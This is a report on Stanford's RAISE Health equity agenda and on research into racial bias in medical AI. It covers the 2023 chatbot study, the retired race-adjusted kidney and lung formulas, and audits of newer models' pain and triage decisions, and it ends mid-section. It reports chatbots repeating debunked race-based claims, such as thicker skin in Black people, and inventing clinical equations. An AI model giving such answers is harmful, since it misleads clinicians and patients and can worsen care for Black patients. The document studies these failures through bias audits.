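# Stanford RAISE Health's equity agenda and Stanford research on bias in medical AI

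## What is RAISE Health, and what does it mean by "equitable"?

RAISE Health, short for Responsible AI for Safe and Equitable Health, is a Stanford University initiative on artificial intelligence in medical research, medical education and patient care. Stanford Medicine, which comprises the university's medical school and its adult and children's health systems, runs it jointly with the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), a research institute that draws on all the university's schools. They launched it on June 14, 2023. Since then it has held a symposium each year and awarded five small grants for research and teaching.

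RAISE Health launched about six months after the release of ChatGPT, the best-known product built on a large language model. These models are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Hospitals had begun to investigate whether such systems could improve care and reduce clinicians' workload. They also had reason to worry about algorithmic bias, which means systematic differences in a tool's errors or recommendations that disadvantage a group of patients. This bias often comes from the training data. A tool trained on records that include few patients from some group may work poorly for that group.

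AI could also inherit an older problem from medicine called race-based medicine, which means treating a patient's race as a biological fact when interpreting tests or choosing treatment. For years, laboratories adjusted a standard estimate of kidney function when the patient was Black. Plenty of medical text still contains such rules, and language models learn from text. In 2023, Stanford-led researchers found that chatbots repeated debunked racial claims, though this was separate faculty research, not produced by RAISE Health.

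### Aims, leaders and the promised framework

Lloyd Minor, dean of the medical school, and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and co-director of HAI, led the initiative at its launch. The announcement from Stanford HAI (2023) listed three aims: to build a "go-to platform" for responsible AI in health and medicine, to define a structured framework of ethical standards and safeguards, and to bring experts and decision-makers together regularly. The platform would hold standards, tools, models, data and research from Stanford and elsewhere.

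The leadership has since changed slightly. In *Stanford Health AI week convenes experts in AI, biomedicine, education, pediatrics*, a June 2025 article, Stanford Medicine writer Hanae Armitage identified James Landay, another computer scientist and HAI co-director, as co-lead with Minor. In March 2026, the initiative's official Stanford Medicine page listed Minor and Li as executive sponsors.

RAISE Health has held the meetings, but as of December 2026 it does not appear to have published a framework of its own. In March 2026, nearly three years after the launch, the official page still listed "defining a structured framework" among the initiative's areas of focus, with no framework document beside it. Elsewhere, the aim had become looser. In Stanford University's *2024 RAISE Health Seed Grants* (2024), a call for proposals from August of that year, the stated purpose was to "share frameworks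 for ethical AI development and use," which RAISE Health could do without writing one. In an interview with Brunswick Review (2025) the following March, Stanford Medicine still wanted to "lead efforts to create" shared standards.

Other parts of Stanford have produced material that serves some of the same purposes. Stanford Health Care, the adult health system, uses guidance called FURM (Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models) to assess tools before relying on them. Stanford HAI cites as examples a detector for peripheral arterial disease and a risk model for cancer patients. Another Stanford group, HEAL-AI, publishes sample ethics assessments of individual tools, including one that writes summary notes of clinic visits. FURM and the HEAL-AI assessments are good starting points for learning about Stanford's working practice on medical AI, but neither appears to be the framework that RAISE Health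 announced in 2023.

### How the wording changed

Although "equitable" is part of the initiative's name, the launch announcement does not define it. It comes closest with Minor's hope that the technology would advance "in line with the interests of everyone." Minor gave a more exact standard, about the gap between groups, in *Defining AI's place in health and medicine*, a dean's letter from the initiative's early days. Minor wrote that it was central to the mission that AI "does not worsen current health inequalities but rather helps eliminate them."

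RAISE Health published full definitions of its three principles, which it also calls pillars, with the August 2024 call for proposals. Responsible AI is transparent, fair and accountable, protects patients' privacy and helps clinicians decide. Safe AI is reliable and accurate, and performs consistently across the conditions in which people will use it. Equitable AI means that the use of AI should respect human rights and societal values and benefit all communities. It also means that "members of groups under-represented in biomedical research" should receive high-quality, evidence-based care that AI tools accurately reflect.

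The clause about under-represented groups is the most useful part because a reviewer could test a tool against it, by working out which patients medical research has neglected and checking how well the tool serves them. But the call does not list the groups or set a minimum level of performance.

The definition had been cut to one line by March 18, 2025, when Stanford Medicine announced the winning projects. *RAISE Health inaugural seed grant recipients announced* (Armitage, 2025) defines equitable as using AI "in ways that respect human rights and benefit all community members." This version no longer mentions under-represented groups or disparities, and Armitage gives no reason for the change. The other two definitions are also shorter in the announcement. For example, the definition of "safe" no longer includes the word "accuracy."

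The same tool can meet one of these definitions and fail another. Suppose a hypothetical diagnostic tool cuts missed diagnoses from 12% to 4% among well-studied patients and from 20% to 18% among understudied patients. Both groups benefit, so the tool meets the 2025 definition. But the gap between them grows from 8 percentage points to 14, so the tool fails the standard in Minor's letter. Whether it meets the 2024 definition depends on whether an 18% miss rate counts as high-quality care, and it is hard to see how it could when the rate for other patients is 4%.

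The 2025 announcement still covers algorithmic bias, but under the "responsible" pillar, as the earlier version did. In both, that pillar calls for mitigating biases that could lead to disparities in health outcomes. The invented tool would probably conflict with that requirement. RAISE Health's expectations of a tool on behalf of disadvantaged patients are therefore split between the "equitable" and "responsible" entries, and since 2025 most of the concrete content has been under "responsible."

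Equity was also less prominent in the rules for choosing projects than the initiative's name might suggest. Under the 2024 call, reviewers would judge proposals on innovation, feasibility, the team, the mix of disciplines, prospects for continuing the work, and relevance to RAISE Health's objectives of better care, faster research and education. Equity was not a separate criterion. The call did express particular interest in "evaluation methods for fair algorithms," and it required applicants to write a page on the ethical and social problems their work might raise, which a Stanford panel would review. Armitage later reported that projects were selected for their alignment with the three pillars.

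### The five grants

Two of the five projects in Stanford Medicine's *RAISE Health Seed Grants* focus mainly on equity: a new index of patients' illnesses and a study of trust in AI. Each of the five projects received up to $100,000 for a year, for a total of no more than $500,000.

Tina Hernandez-Boussard and Lu Tian, both in the medical school's biomedical informatics department, lead the work on the index. Comorbidities are illnesses that a patient has at the same time, and a comorbidity index combines them into one number. The most common one, the Charlson index of 1987, covers 19 chronic conditions. Each condition adds between 1 and 6 points, depending on how much it contributed to deaths in the original study. Health systems and insurers use these scores to identify patients at high risk, and researchers use them to fairly compare groups of patients who are not equally sick.

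The Stanford team objects that the 1987 index leaves out mental illness, substance abuse and social circumstances, and that its accuracy across diverse populations is uncertain. A patient with severe depression and a drug addiction but none of the index's 19 conditions scores zero, so a clinic that offers extra help to high scorers will pass that patient over. The team plans to use AI and a diverse set of patient records to build an index that combines physical and mental conditions with socioeconomic factors, and software that clinicians can use during a visit.

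Other researchers have already done part of this work. *Charlson comorbidity health analytics* describes adapted versions of the index from 2014 that included depression, bipolar disease, schizophrenia and addiction. Their developers tested them on 186,372 people with union health benefits and on 4,608 patients in Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes. But these versions were meant to predict yearly cost rather than how a patient will fare. The Stanford index's new contributions would probably be the socioeconomic part and evidence that the score works equally well in different populations.

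Jeff Hancock, who studies communication, and the pediatrician Lee Sanders lead the study of trust. They want to know how people from marginalized, multilingual communities respond to the introduction of AI tools in primary care. The team will first work with community organizations to hold focus groups and interviews with 120 Black, Latino and Asian American participants. It will then develop a psychometric scale, a set of questions whose answers combine into a score for trust, and test it on three groups of 1,300 Spanish- and Mandarin-speaking people. A question about trust can shift in meaning when it is translated, so researchers need many answers in each language to tell a real difference in trust from a difference in how people read the question.

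Hancock and Sanders start from the premise that people with limited health literacy or limited English often have less trust in both AI and health care. A US survey of 2,039 people published in 2025, *Patients’ Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence*, gives some reason to doubt the part about health literacy. It found that 65.8% of respondents had little trust in their health system to use AI responsibly, but trust was not associated with health literacy or knowledge of AI. Among people who had experienced discrimination while seeking care, the odds of trusting the system to use AI responsibly were about a third lower, and the odds of believing that it would protect them from harm by AI were 43% lower. These are correlations, but if the same pattern holds in the communities that Hancock and Sanders are studying, better explanations of AI may do little for trust, and the way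 clinics treat people may do more. More trust is not always an improvement, since the tools' performance may warrant some distrust.

Neither project seems to have published results yet. The 2024 call required each team to report its findings and publications to Stanford at the end of the 12 months, and to present at RAISE Health events or contribute to its publications. Grantees had two sessions at the 2025 symposium, but the publications listed in the Boussard Lab's *Lab News*, last updated December 15, 2025, did not include the index.

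Meanwhile, other groups have studied questions similar to those in the trust study. The California Health Care Foundation (CHCF, 2025) held focus groups and online discussions with 172 Californians in the spring of 2025, including 24 who preferred Spanish and 24 who preferred Mandarin. Participants were open to AI if providers used it safely and transparently and let patients opt out. Concerns varied by community. Translation was a priority for people who did not speak English, while Black participants were more skeptical and feared that AI would perpetuate existing bias in the health system. A study of this size can identify people's worries but not how common each one is. Measuring that requires a scale, and Kopka and colleagues (2026) have since validated one for AI-generated advice in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*.

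The remaining three grants bear on equity less directly. Cardiologist Sneha Jain's team has an FDA-cleared tool that finds calcium in the heart's arteries on chest scans taken for other reasons. Dedicated heart scans are uncommon and insurance often does not cover them, so the tool could alert people who would otherwise never learn of their risk. Radiologist Curtis Langlotz leads the design of an AI curriculum for clinicians, from new students to practicing doctors. The argument for it is that poor training could deepen health disparities.

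Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine, leads CuraBench, a system that generates synthetic patient cases for testing AI tools. Users will be able to configure the cases for a specialty or demographic group. Hernandez-Boussard, another grantee, leads the Boussard Lab, which has argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that synthetic data often fail to capture rare conditions, complex comorbidities and people who belong to several minority groups at once. The lab was mainly concerned with using synthetic data to train clinical models, but the objection also applies to testing, because test cases with those gaps could not reveal a tool's mistakes on the missing patients.

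According to Stanford HAI's *RAISE Health Seed Grants* (2026), RAISE Health opened a second round of grants on November 2, 2026, and is accepting applications until January 19, 2027. It expects to offer another five one-year grants of up to $100,000. The subjects of interest are still education, ethical and legal questions, and ways to evaluate whether algorithms are fair. HAI's overview does not define the three pillars and refers applicants to the call itself for the criteria. The overview of the earlier round, Stanford HAI's *RAISE Health Seed Grants* (2024), did not define them either, so the lack of definitions does not indicate a further change.

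### Equity at the symposia

Nearly 4,000 people attended the first RAISE Health symposium, on May 14, 2024. According to Stanford Report's *Inaugural RAISE Health symposium tackles AI’s role in medicine*, much of the discussion of equity concerned data that researchers fail to collect. Several panelists pointed to the social determinants of health, which are conditions outside the clinic, such as income, education and neighborhood, that affect people's health. Michelle Williams, an epidemiologist at Harvard, called for better data on people's behavior and their social and physical surroundings. Natalie Pageler, a Stanford pediatrician, said that pooled cancer data often exclude pregnant people, which biases any model built on the data.

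David Magnus, a Stanford professor of pediatrics and of medicine, warned that some groups have worse health because of their social conditions, and that an AI system can pick up this pattern and reinforce it through its output. More data will not fix this problem. The warning also applies to the new comorbidity index. If a score predicts that poorer patients will do badly, a hospital could use it to give them more help or to excuse its own worse results with them. The panelists were hopeful, however, that AI would also provide new ways to detect biased decisions, whether made by people or machines.

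Cost is an obstacle to all this checking. Shah estimated that if each of 123 fellowship and residency programs tested and deployed a single model with full rigor at every site, the total cost would be $138 billion. Separate checks for each group of patients would presumably raise the cost.

Speakers at the second symposium, on June 2, 2025, discussed evaluation and the role of patients. Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist who works with Shah on CuraBench, said that few evaluations of medical AI look at bias or fairness. Stanford Medicine's *2025 RAISE Health Symposium* (2025) also had a panel on putting patients at the center of AI design. The sharpest criticism that Armitage reported came from Andrea Downing of The Light Collective, a patient advocacy group. Downing called much of patient involvement "very performative," as when an organization gives patients a seat on a committee that has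 no connection to their community's needs. Downing said patients often want to be colleagues, co-investigators and board members rather than be offered focus groups or gift cards.

RAISE Health's own grants meet that standard unevenly. Hancock and Sanders promised to work closely with community organizations, but much of their method consists of focus groups. Every investigator Stanford Medicine lists for the five projects has a post in a Stanford department.

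Equity came up at the third symposium, held on June 2, 2026, as a matter of access to advice. Stanford University's *RAISE Health Symposium* (2026) does not mention equity in its description of the event, whereas the 2025 program included the aim of making sure that AI "benefits all." The 2026 description is only two paragraphs long, however, so the omission is thin evidence of what the event covered. Stanford Report's *9 big ideas from Stanford Health AI week* recounts the experience of Sue Sheridan, head of Patients for Patient Safety US. In 2024 one side of her face began to droop, and an emergency physician advised doing nothing. A chatbot suggested Bell's palsy, a sudden weakness of the facial muscles, and stressed that treatment had to begin within 72 hours. A second emergency department confirmed the diagnosis and treated her in time to limit permanent paralysis. Sheridan told the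 audience that millions of people without timely access to a clinician already use AI "at the speed of desperation," especially in rural, underinsured or mistrustful communities.

At the same symposium, Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, doubted that having a human review AI output, the usual safeguard, works. He argued that someone who has seen a model get 25 answers right in a row will not look carefully at the next one. Patients who consult a chatbot because they cannot reach a clinician lack even that safeguard. Sheridan had a second hospital to confirm what the chatbot suggested. For people without that option, AI can narrow the gap in care only if its answers are as good for them as for everyone else.

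## What did the 2023 Stanford study ask chatbots, and what did it find?

In the Stanford-led study *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) asked four popular chatbots nine questions about race and medicine. All four gave some debunked or unsupported answers. The researchers based their questions on formulas that medicine had recently abandoned and on false beliefs that an earlier study had found among medical trainees.

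### Race in the kidney equation

The kidneys remove creatinine, a waste product of muscle, from the blood. When they fail, creatinine builds up. Laboratories therefore use a creatinine test to calculate a patient's estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how much fluid the kidneys filter each minute.

In 2021, the most common equation in the United States was one from 2009 that raised the result for Black patients by 15.9%. For a man with creatinine above 0.9 milligrams per deciliter, NIDDK's *Previous eGFR Equations for Reference*, a page from the US government's kidney research institute, gives it as:

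eGFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^(−1.209) × 0.993^(age) × 1.159 if Black

The 2021 replacement, in NIDDK's *eGFR Equations for Adults*, has no term for race:

eGFR = 142 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^(−1.200) × 0.9938^(age)

For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.5, the creatinine term in the 2009 equation is 0.194 and the age term is 0.656. Multiplying 141 by both terms gives an eGFR of 17.9. If his record lists him as Black, the last factor raises it to 20.8.

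These few points could affect his chance of a transplant. US adults can start to accrue waiting time for a kidney once their eGFR is 20 or less, according to the *Implementation notice* from the nonprofit United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS).

| Equation | His eGFR | Can he start earning waiting time? |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, if he is not Black | 17.9 | Yes |
| 2009, if he is Black | 20.8 | No |
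| 2021, whatever his race | 19.2 | Yes |

Under the 2009 equation, a 60-year-old Black man needed a creatinine of about 3.6 to qualify, while other men his age qualified at about 3.2. An older equation used a larger factor, 1.212. Organ Donation Alliance's *eGFR Patient Notification Letter 1 AA sample* (2023), a template for letters to Black patients, includes an example that matches that factor. Two 60-year-old men both have a creatinine of 3.3, but the Black man's eGFR is 23.3 and the other man's is 19.2.

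The factor came from a real pattern in the 10 studies that the developers of the 2009 equation pooled, which had measured kidney function more directly. At the same creatinine, age and sex, Black participants had better kidney function on average. According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, a review for pharmacists, the developers suggested that Black people had more muscle and so produced more creatinine. That explanation was a guess, and *Reassessing the Use of Race in Clinical Algorithms* (Kamalumpundi, Gonzalez Bravo and colleagues, 2024) calls it unfounded. The 2009 paper, *A new equation to estimate glomerular filtration rate*, also listed the small number of participants from racial and ethnic minorities among its limitations.

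In 2021, a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology advised all US laboratories to switch immediately to the race-free equation. On average, the new equation overestimates kidney function by about 4% in non-Black patients and underestimates it by about 4% in Black patients. NIDDK recommends adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, especially when a result is close to a decision threshold, as this man's is.

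The US transplant network banned race-based eGFR in June 2022. From January 2023, it also had a policy of restoring the waiting time that Black candidates had lost, according to OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received a median of 1.7 extra years, according to HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026). Hospitals were therefore still correcting the effects of the old equation when the Stanford team began testing chatbots. In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organizations were still urging a nationwide switch to race-free eGFR for decisions about medication.

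### Race in the breathing test

Spirometry compares the air a patient exhales with the value expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. For many years, many laboratories lowered the expected value by 10–15% for patients of African or Asian ancestry, according to *Ethnicity corrections in pulmonary function test reports* (Hughes, 2024).

A lower expected value makes a poor result look better. Suppose a patient exhales 3 liters when the expected value is 4, which is 75% of expected. If the laboratory cuts the expected value by 13%, to about 3.5 liters, the same breath is 86% of expected. A doctor may then see less reason to investigate.

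The practice has roots in slavery. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues, 2025) traces it to Samuel Cartwright, a 19th-century plantation physician. He reported that enslaved Black Americans had about 20% lower lung function than free white Americans, and took this as evidence that Black people were biologically suited to slavery. Later researchers also blamed innate biology and overlooked malnutrition, poor living conditions and lack of health care. A 1974 study found a 13% gap in lung function between Black and white asbestos workers, again without properly accounting for their circumstances. Modified versions of that figure ended up in spirometers around the world.

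The American Thoracic Society, a professional body for lung specialists, withdrew its support for the practice on March 30, 2023. Its announcement, *ATS Publishes Official Statement on Race, Ethnicity and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* (2023), explained why race and ethnicity should no longer affect how clinicians interpret spirometry. The recommended replacement uses an average across groups. The full statement, *Race and Ethnicity in Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* (2023), cautioned that the effects of the change were uncertain and could include harms.

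### False beliefs among medical trainees

The remaining questions drew mostly on a study of trainees' beliefs, *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations* (Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues, 2016). In it, 222 white medical students and residents rated 15 statements about biological differences between Black and white people, 11 of them false. About half rated at least one false statement as possibly, probably or definitely true. The most popular false statement was that Black people have thicker skin, which 40% of first-year students and 25% of residents accepted. Almost no one accepted that white people have larger brains.

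The trainees also read two mock cases, one about a Black patient and one about a white patient. Those who held more false beliefs rated the Black patient's pain lower than the white patient's, and their treatment recommendations were less accurate. Those who held few false beliefs rated the Black patient's pain higher and showed no bias in treatment. This correlation does not establish that the beliefs caused the bias.

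In a follow-up, *False beliefs are associated with racial bias in pain assessment*, Trawalter, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) looked at the non-white trainees from the same survey. These trainees held the false beliefs about as often as white trainees, but the beliefs did not predict biased pain ratings or treatment. The group was smaller, at 111 people, so the study could have missed a weak link. Still, it seems possible to hold one of these beliefs without applying it to a patient.

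### How the chatbot study worked

Omiye and colleagues tested ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) and the more advanced GPT-4, both from OpenAI, along with Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. Four physicians wrote the nine questions. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, the team ran each question five times per model, clearing the conversation after each run. The tests took place between May 18 and August 3, 2023, and produced 45 responses per model, or 180 in total.

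Two physicians checked every response for debunked race-based content, and a third settled their only disagreement, which suggests that such content was usually easy to recognize.

The team ran its first tests from May 18 to May 26, before RAISE Health launched, and posted a preprint a few weeks after the launch. The final paper appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* on October 20. Two of the five authors, Tofunmi Omiye and Roxana Daneshjou, worked at Stanford's medical school. The funding statement lists the Stanford Catalyst Program and several grants, including one from the National Cancer Institute, but does not mention RAISE Health.

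### What the chatbots answered

The team asked the chatbots how to calculate eGFR, a measure of kidney function, both in general and for a Black woman. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both recommended using race in some answers to the general question, even though it did not mention race. In some runs, both also justified this by claiming that Black people have different muscle mass and therefore higher creatinine. Their answers about a Black woman were similar. Bard did not respond to the general question until the team changed "calculate" to "estimate."

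Three questions were about how to calculate lung capacity for a Black man, a Black woman, and a person whose race was not given. All four models gave race-based answers when the question mentioned a Black patient. In one response, GPT-4 put "normal" lung function 10–15% lower for Black people than for white people of the same age and body size. None of the models brought up race when the question left it out.

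So a user could get the kidney error without mentioning race, whereas the lung error appeared only when the question mentioned it. One likely reason is that race was a term in the standard kidney equation, so ordinary explanations of eGFR included it. But a model update could also account for some of the contrast. The preprint had only eight questions, and the team added the lung question without race later. The published paper lists both May and August versions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, and the team may have put the added question only to the August versions.

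The models did worst on skin thickness, with all four giving false information about differences between Black and white people. They did best on brain size. All four correctly answered that white people do not have larger brains, and some responses called such ideas racist. Almost all the answers about the genetic basis of race were appropriate. Claude correctly described race as a social construct with no biological validity, but partly contradicted this by adding that it reflects "many subtle genetic influences."

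The models gave different answers to the question about pain thresholds. GPT-4 answered correctly in all five runs and described the harm that unequal treatment of pain does to Black patients. Claude sometimes claimed a biological difference, and once cited higher levels of a receptor involved in detecting pain. Bard reported no difference in threshold but speculated that some Black patients hide pain because they see it as weakness. This was the answer that required a third physician.

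These results loosely match what trainees believed in 2016, when about a third of the white trainees accepted the claim about skin and about 1% accepted the claim about brains. Omiye and colleagues suggest that a later stage of training, in which people grade a model's answers, may have corrected the most notorious falsehoods but not others. They could not check this because the companies do not disclose enough about how they train their models.

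The team also noticed that the models had invented equations for both eGFR and lung capacity, which could harm patients of any race, but it did not count these cases systematically.

### How far the results go

Omiye and colleagues treated any harmful answer as notable, as in red teaming, where testers try to make a system fail so that its developers can fix it. This approach can show that a model sometimes repeats a racial falsehood, but five runs are too few to show how often.

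If a model gives a harmful answer to a question 20% of the time, five runs will miss the fault about 33% of the time (0.8 multiplied by itself five times). Even if the fault appears in 45% of runs, five runs will miss it about one time in 20. Finding one bad answer in five is hardly more informative than finding none, since it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. The researchers acknowledge this limit, which they attribute to the work of having people assess every answer, and note that more runs could reveal more problems. They also warn against judging a model on a single run.

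Some of the answers combined a real measurement with a false conclusion. GPT-4's 10–15% is close to the gap reported in *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations*, which puts Black people's lung function 12–15% lower on average after adjusting for age, sex and height. The mistake was to call the lower value normal. A group's average can be low because more of its members have breathed polluted air or gone without health care. A low reading is also a concern for Black patients because lower lung function is associated with higher mortality regardless of race, according to *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients*.

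Press coverage left out this distinction. The Stanford Daily's *AI models propagate false race-based medical information, Stanford researchers find* (2023) called GPT-4's figure false. Creatinine requires the same care. Omiye and colleagues are right to reject the muscle claim, but the 2008 study they cite against it found higher creatinine in Black patients with kidney disease that nutrition and body composition could not fully explain. A good chatbot answer would include the measured gap, the dispute over its causes, and the reason doctors no longer adjust for it.

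The errors about lungs are more excusable than those about kidneys because the lung guidance had changed more recently. The tests began just seven weeks after the American Thoracic Society's announcement, so a doctor who gave GPT-4's answer about lungs would have been only slightly out of date. Text used to train a model before the announcement would have contained mostly the old advice. The kidney recommendation dated from 2021. Omiye and colleagues point out that models may absorb outdated claims because they do not assess the quality of research during training.

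The study also had no human comparison, so it doesn't show whether a doctor would get better or worse information from a chatbot than from a colleague. The researchers come closest to addressing this when they argue that doctors have their own biases and may not know the latest guidance, so a chatbot could steer them toward biased decisions. This is plausible, but the study did not test any decisions. As the non-white trainees in the 2016 survey showed, false beliefs and biased treatment do not always go together, so a chatbot that is wrong about skin thickness might still recommend the right painkiller.

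Omiye and colleagues concluded that the models were not ready for clinical use. Their results are a strong reason to test a model before relying on it, but whether a model is ready also depends on the task. In an Associated Press report, which Andscape published as *New study says AI chatbots perpetuate racism in health care*, Adam Rodman, an internal medicine doctor in Boston, praised the study for defining the models' strengths and weaknesses. But he criticized its approach, saying that "no one in their right mind" in medicine would ask a chatbot to calculate kidney function. This objection is stronger against the questions about equations than against those about skin and pain. Daneshjou, a dermatologist, told the AP that some patients had already asked chatbots to help diagnose their symptoms before an appointment.

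OpenAI and Google told the AP that they were working to reduce bias in their models and to have them tell users that chatbots are no substitute for medical professionals. Google added that people should "refrain from relying on Bard for medical advice." Neither company disputed the findings in its reply, as reported. The AP report includes no response from Anthropic. Rodman later co-wrote *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race* (Deb and Rodman, 2024), which supplied the missing human baseline.

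## Do newer models still show racial bias in medical answers?

Recent language models show little sign of treating Black patients worse than otherwise identical white patients in short written cases. Two audits from late 2026 found only small racial differences, most of which favored Black patients. It is less clear whether current models still repeat debunked claims about race, because the best evidence on that comes from older models.

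A model that repeats a false claim may still treat patients equally, so these are separate questions. A third is whether several models working as a team treat patients equally, since a team may behave differently from its individual models.

### False claims about race

Google researchers asked two of the company's medical models, Med-PaLM and its successor Med-PaLM 2, the nine questions from the 2023 Stanford study. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) report in *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* that Med-PaLM 2 gave sound answers about lung capacity, brain size and the genetic basis of race. But it repeated the false claim about skin thickness. It also recommended kidney calculators that adjust for race over the newer ones that do not, and gave wrong numbers for the calculators it mentioned.

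The answers about lungs were better than those from the four chatbots in the Stanford study. But Google used a fixed prompt and settings that remove randomness, so its test could not reveal errors that appear only in some runs.

The test also showed that human graders can miss racial bias. Five physicians and five health equity experts judged each answer. Only one person in each group flagged the claim about skin, and most graders did not flag the race-based kidney advice. The physicians in the Stanford study had agreed almost every time, probably because they were looking specifically for debunked race-based content. Google's graders had a list of six kinds of bias, including stereotypes and the omission of social causes. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may be less sensitive than they wanted. On a different set of questions, physicians found bias in 7.8% of Med-PaLM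 2's answers and equity experts in 22%, so a low count can reflect the choice of graders as much as the quality of the answers.

In March 2024, Deb and Rodman gave GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro the pain cases and the statements about race from Hoffman and colleagues' study of medical trainees. For each trainee, they created a "twin" by telling the model that person's age, sex and year of training. Gemini Pro rated 24% of the false statements as at least possibly true, compared with 12% for the trainees and 9% for GPT-4. The difference between GPT-4 and the trainees was not statistically significant.

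Overall, neither the models nor the trainees rated pain significantly differently by race. But Deb and Rodman found that Black patients were less likely to receive a high rating when the rater held more false beliefs, and they concluded that models show the same pattern as people. The evidence for that conclusion is weak because their analysis pooled people and models, and the estimate comparing the role of false beliefs in GPT-4 and in trainees was very imprecise. Its 95% interval ran from 0.00 to more than 1,300, where 1 would mean no difference.

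### How a counterfactual audit works

A counterfactual audit tests a model for unequal treatment by changing only a patient's stated or implied identity and checking whether the answer changes. Researchers write several versions of a medical case, such as one about "a 38-year-old Black woman" and another about a white man of the same age. They send each version to the model several times and compare the answers. Any systematic difference must come from the patient's identity, because nothing else has changed.

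Some differences will appear by chance, however, because models usually choose their words partly at random. The noise floor is how often a model's answer changes when researchers rerun the same prompt. Suppose a model recommends a strong opioid in 10% of runs for a certain case, whatever the patient's race. If an auditor compares one answer about a Black patient with one about a white patient, the two will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). The auditor could truthfully report that 18% of answers changed when the race changed, even though race had no effect on the model's recommendations.

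*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reports that Bellibatlu and colleagues measured noise floors from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models. In one system, the floor was 2.2% for decisions to escalate to intensive care but 17.9% for caution about controlled substances. An auditor could therefore easily mistake noise for bias in opioid decisions.

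A model may be biased even if it changes its answers no more often than the noise floor. Noise should push answers in both directions about equally, so if nearly every change disadvantages the same group, the cause may be bias. An auditor needs to check the direction of the changes as well as their number.

### An audit of pain treatment

Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations in November 2026. Each configuration was a model with a particular setting, such as whether it reasons at length before answering. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Many of the others were open-weight models, which hospitals can download and run on their own computers. Each model played a physician rating a patient's pain from 0 to 10 and making a decision about opioids. The patients were men and women of four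 races, and the researchers compared every other group with white men.

Young and Matthews began with four small open-weight models and six cases. In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and the models copied it in 61% to 100% of their answers. An audit using such cases would find no bias because the models would not be judging the pain themselves. The researchers replaced the ratings with descriptions of behavior, such as pacing or guarding a leg.

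They then measured how often each model changed its mind about a strong opioid. When the prompt stated the patient's race and sex, switching to a different patient changed the decision only slightly more often than asking about the same patient again:

| Model | Same patient, asked again | Different race or sex |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 17.9% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.2% | 6.4% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 17.1% | 18.8% |
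| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.9% | 4.5% |

In another version, only the patient's name hinted at race. Gemma appeared to rate white men's pain slightly lower than other patients'. The researchers used two names for each group, and nearly all of the gap came from one of the white men's names, Greg Baker. Other patients' ratings were on average 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's, but only 0.01 points higher than those of the other white man, Todd Walsh. If the researchers had used only Greg Baker, they might have mistaken the effect of one name for racial bias.

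The main evidence comes from 50 more cases, which a clinician wrote for a public dataset called Q-Pain. Its developers had used it to find differences by race and gender in the much older models GPT-2 and GPT-3. Across both sets of cases, Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons between white men and another group, and 25 passed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. With so many comparisons, some will pass by chance, so the researchers applied a correction that limits the share of false alarms, and none of the 25 remained significant. For pain ratings in the Q-Pain cases, the data ruled out racial or sex differences much larger than a quarter of a point.

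Six differences were statistically significant under a less strict correction, which covered only seven comparisons at a time. All six favored Black patients over white men and appeared when the prompt stated the patient's race. For example, DeepSeek with reasoning turned on offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to white men. Young and Matthews suggest that companies may have trained their models to respond carefully when a user mentions race, but they did not test this.

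The results for opioids are less reassuring than those for pain ratings. The researchers could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in the six-case study, or about 16 points even with the 50 Q-Pain cases. Gaps that large would matter a great deal to patients. The Q-Pain cases may also have been too easy. In all 50, the clinician's reference answer was to offer an opioid at the low dose, and nine of the 17 configurations tested on them offered one to white men at least 95% of the time. Bias may be more likely to appear in cases where a doctor could reasonably refuse an opioid.

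Recommendations varied far more between models than between patients. For the same white male patients, Gemma 3 12B recommended the high dose in 6% of answers and Llama 3.2 3B in 93%. A full-size copy of the Gemma model on a commercial service recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often than a compressed copy on a local computer, although the software and prompt format also differed. A hospital that audits one version of a model therefore cannot assume that the result applies to another.

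DeepNeuro.ai, a company that Young and Matthews own, paid for the study. They did not register their plans in advance, and they wrote their hypotheses after seeing the first results. But they published all 58,080 responses, so other researchers can check the analysis. The three proprietary models were lightweight ones from 2025, so the study does not show how the companies' strongest current models would perform.

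### Teams of models

Some developers now have several models discuss a case before reaching a decision, hoping they will correct each other's mistakes. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested whether this removes racial bias and found that it did not.

Each team consisted of five copies of one open-weight model. The copies first assessed a patient separately, then discussed the case for two rounds, and a final step combined their answers. The researchers tested five models in four layouts, which determined which answers each copy could read. In one layout, every copy read all the others' answers. In the other three, the copies were connected in a ring, in a chain or through a hub. The 120 cases came from real emergency department records, and the main decision was a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

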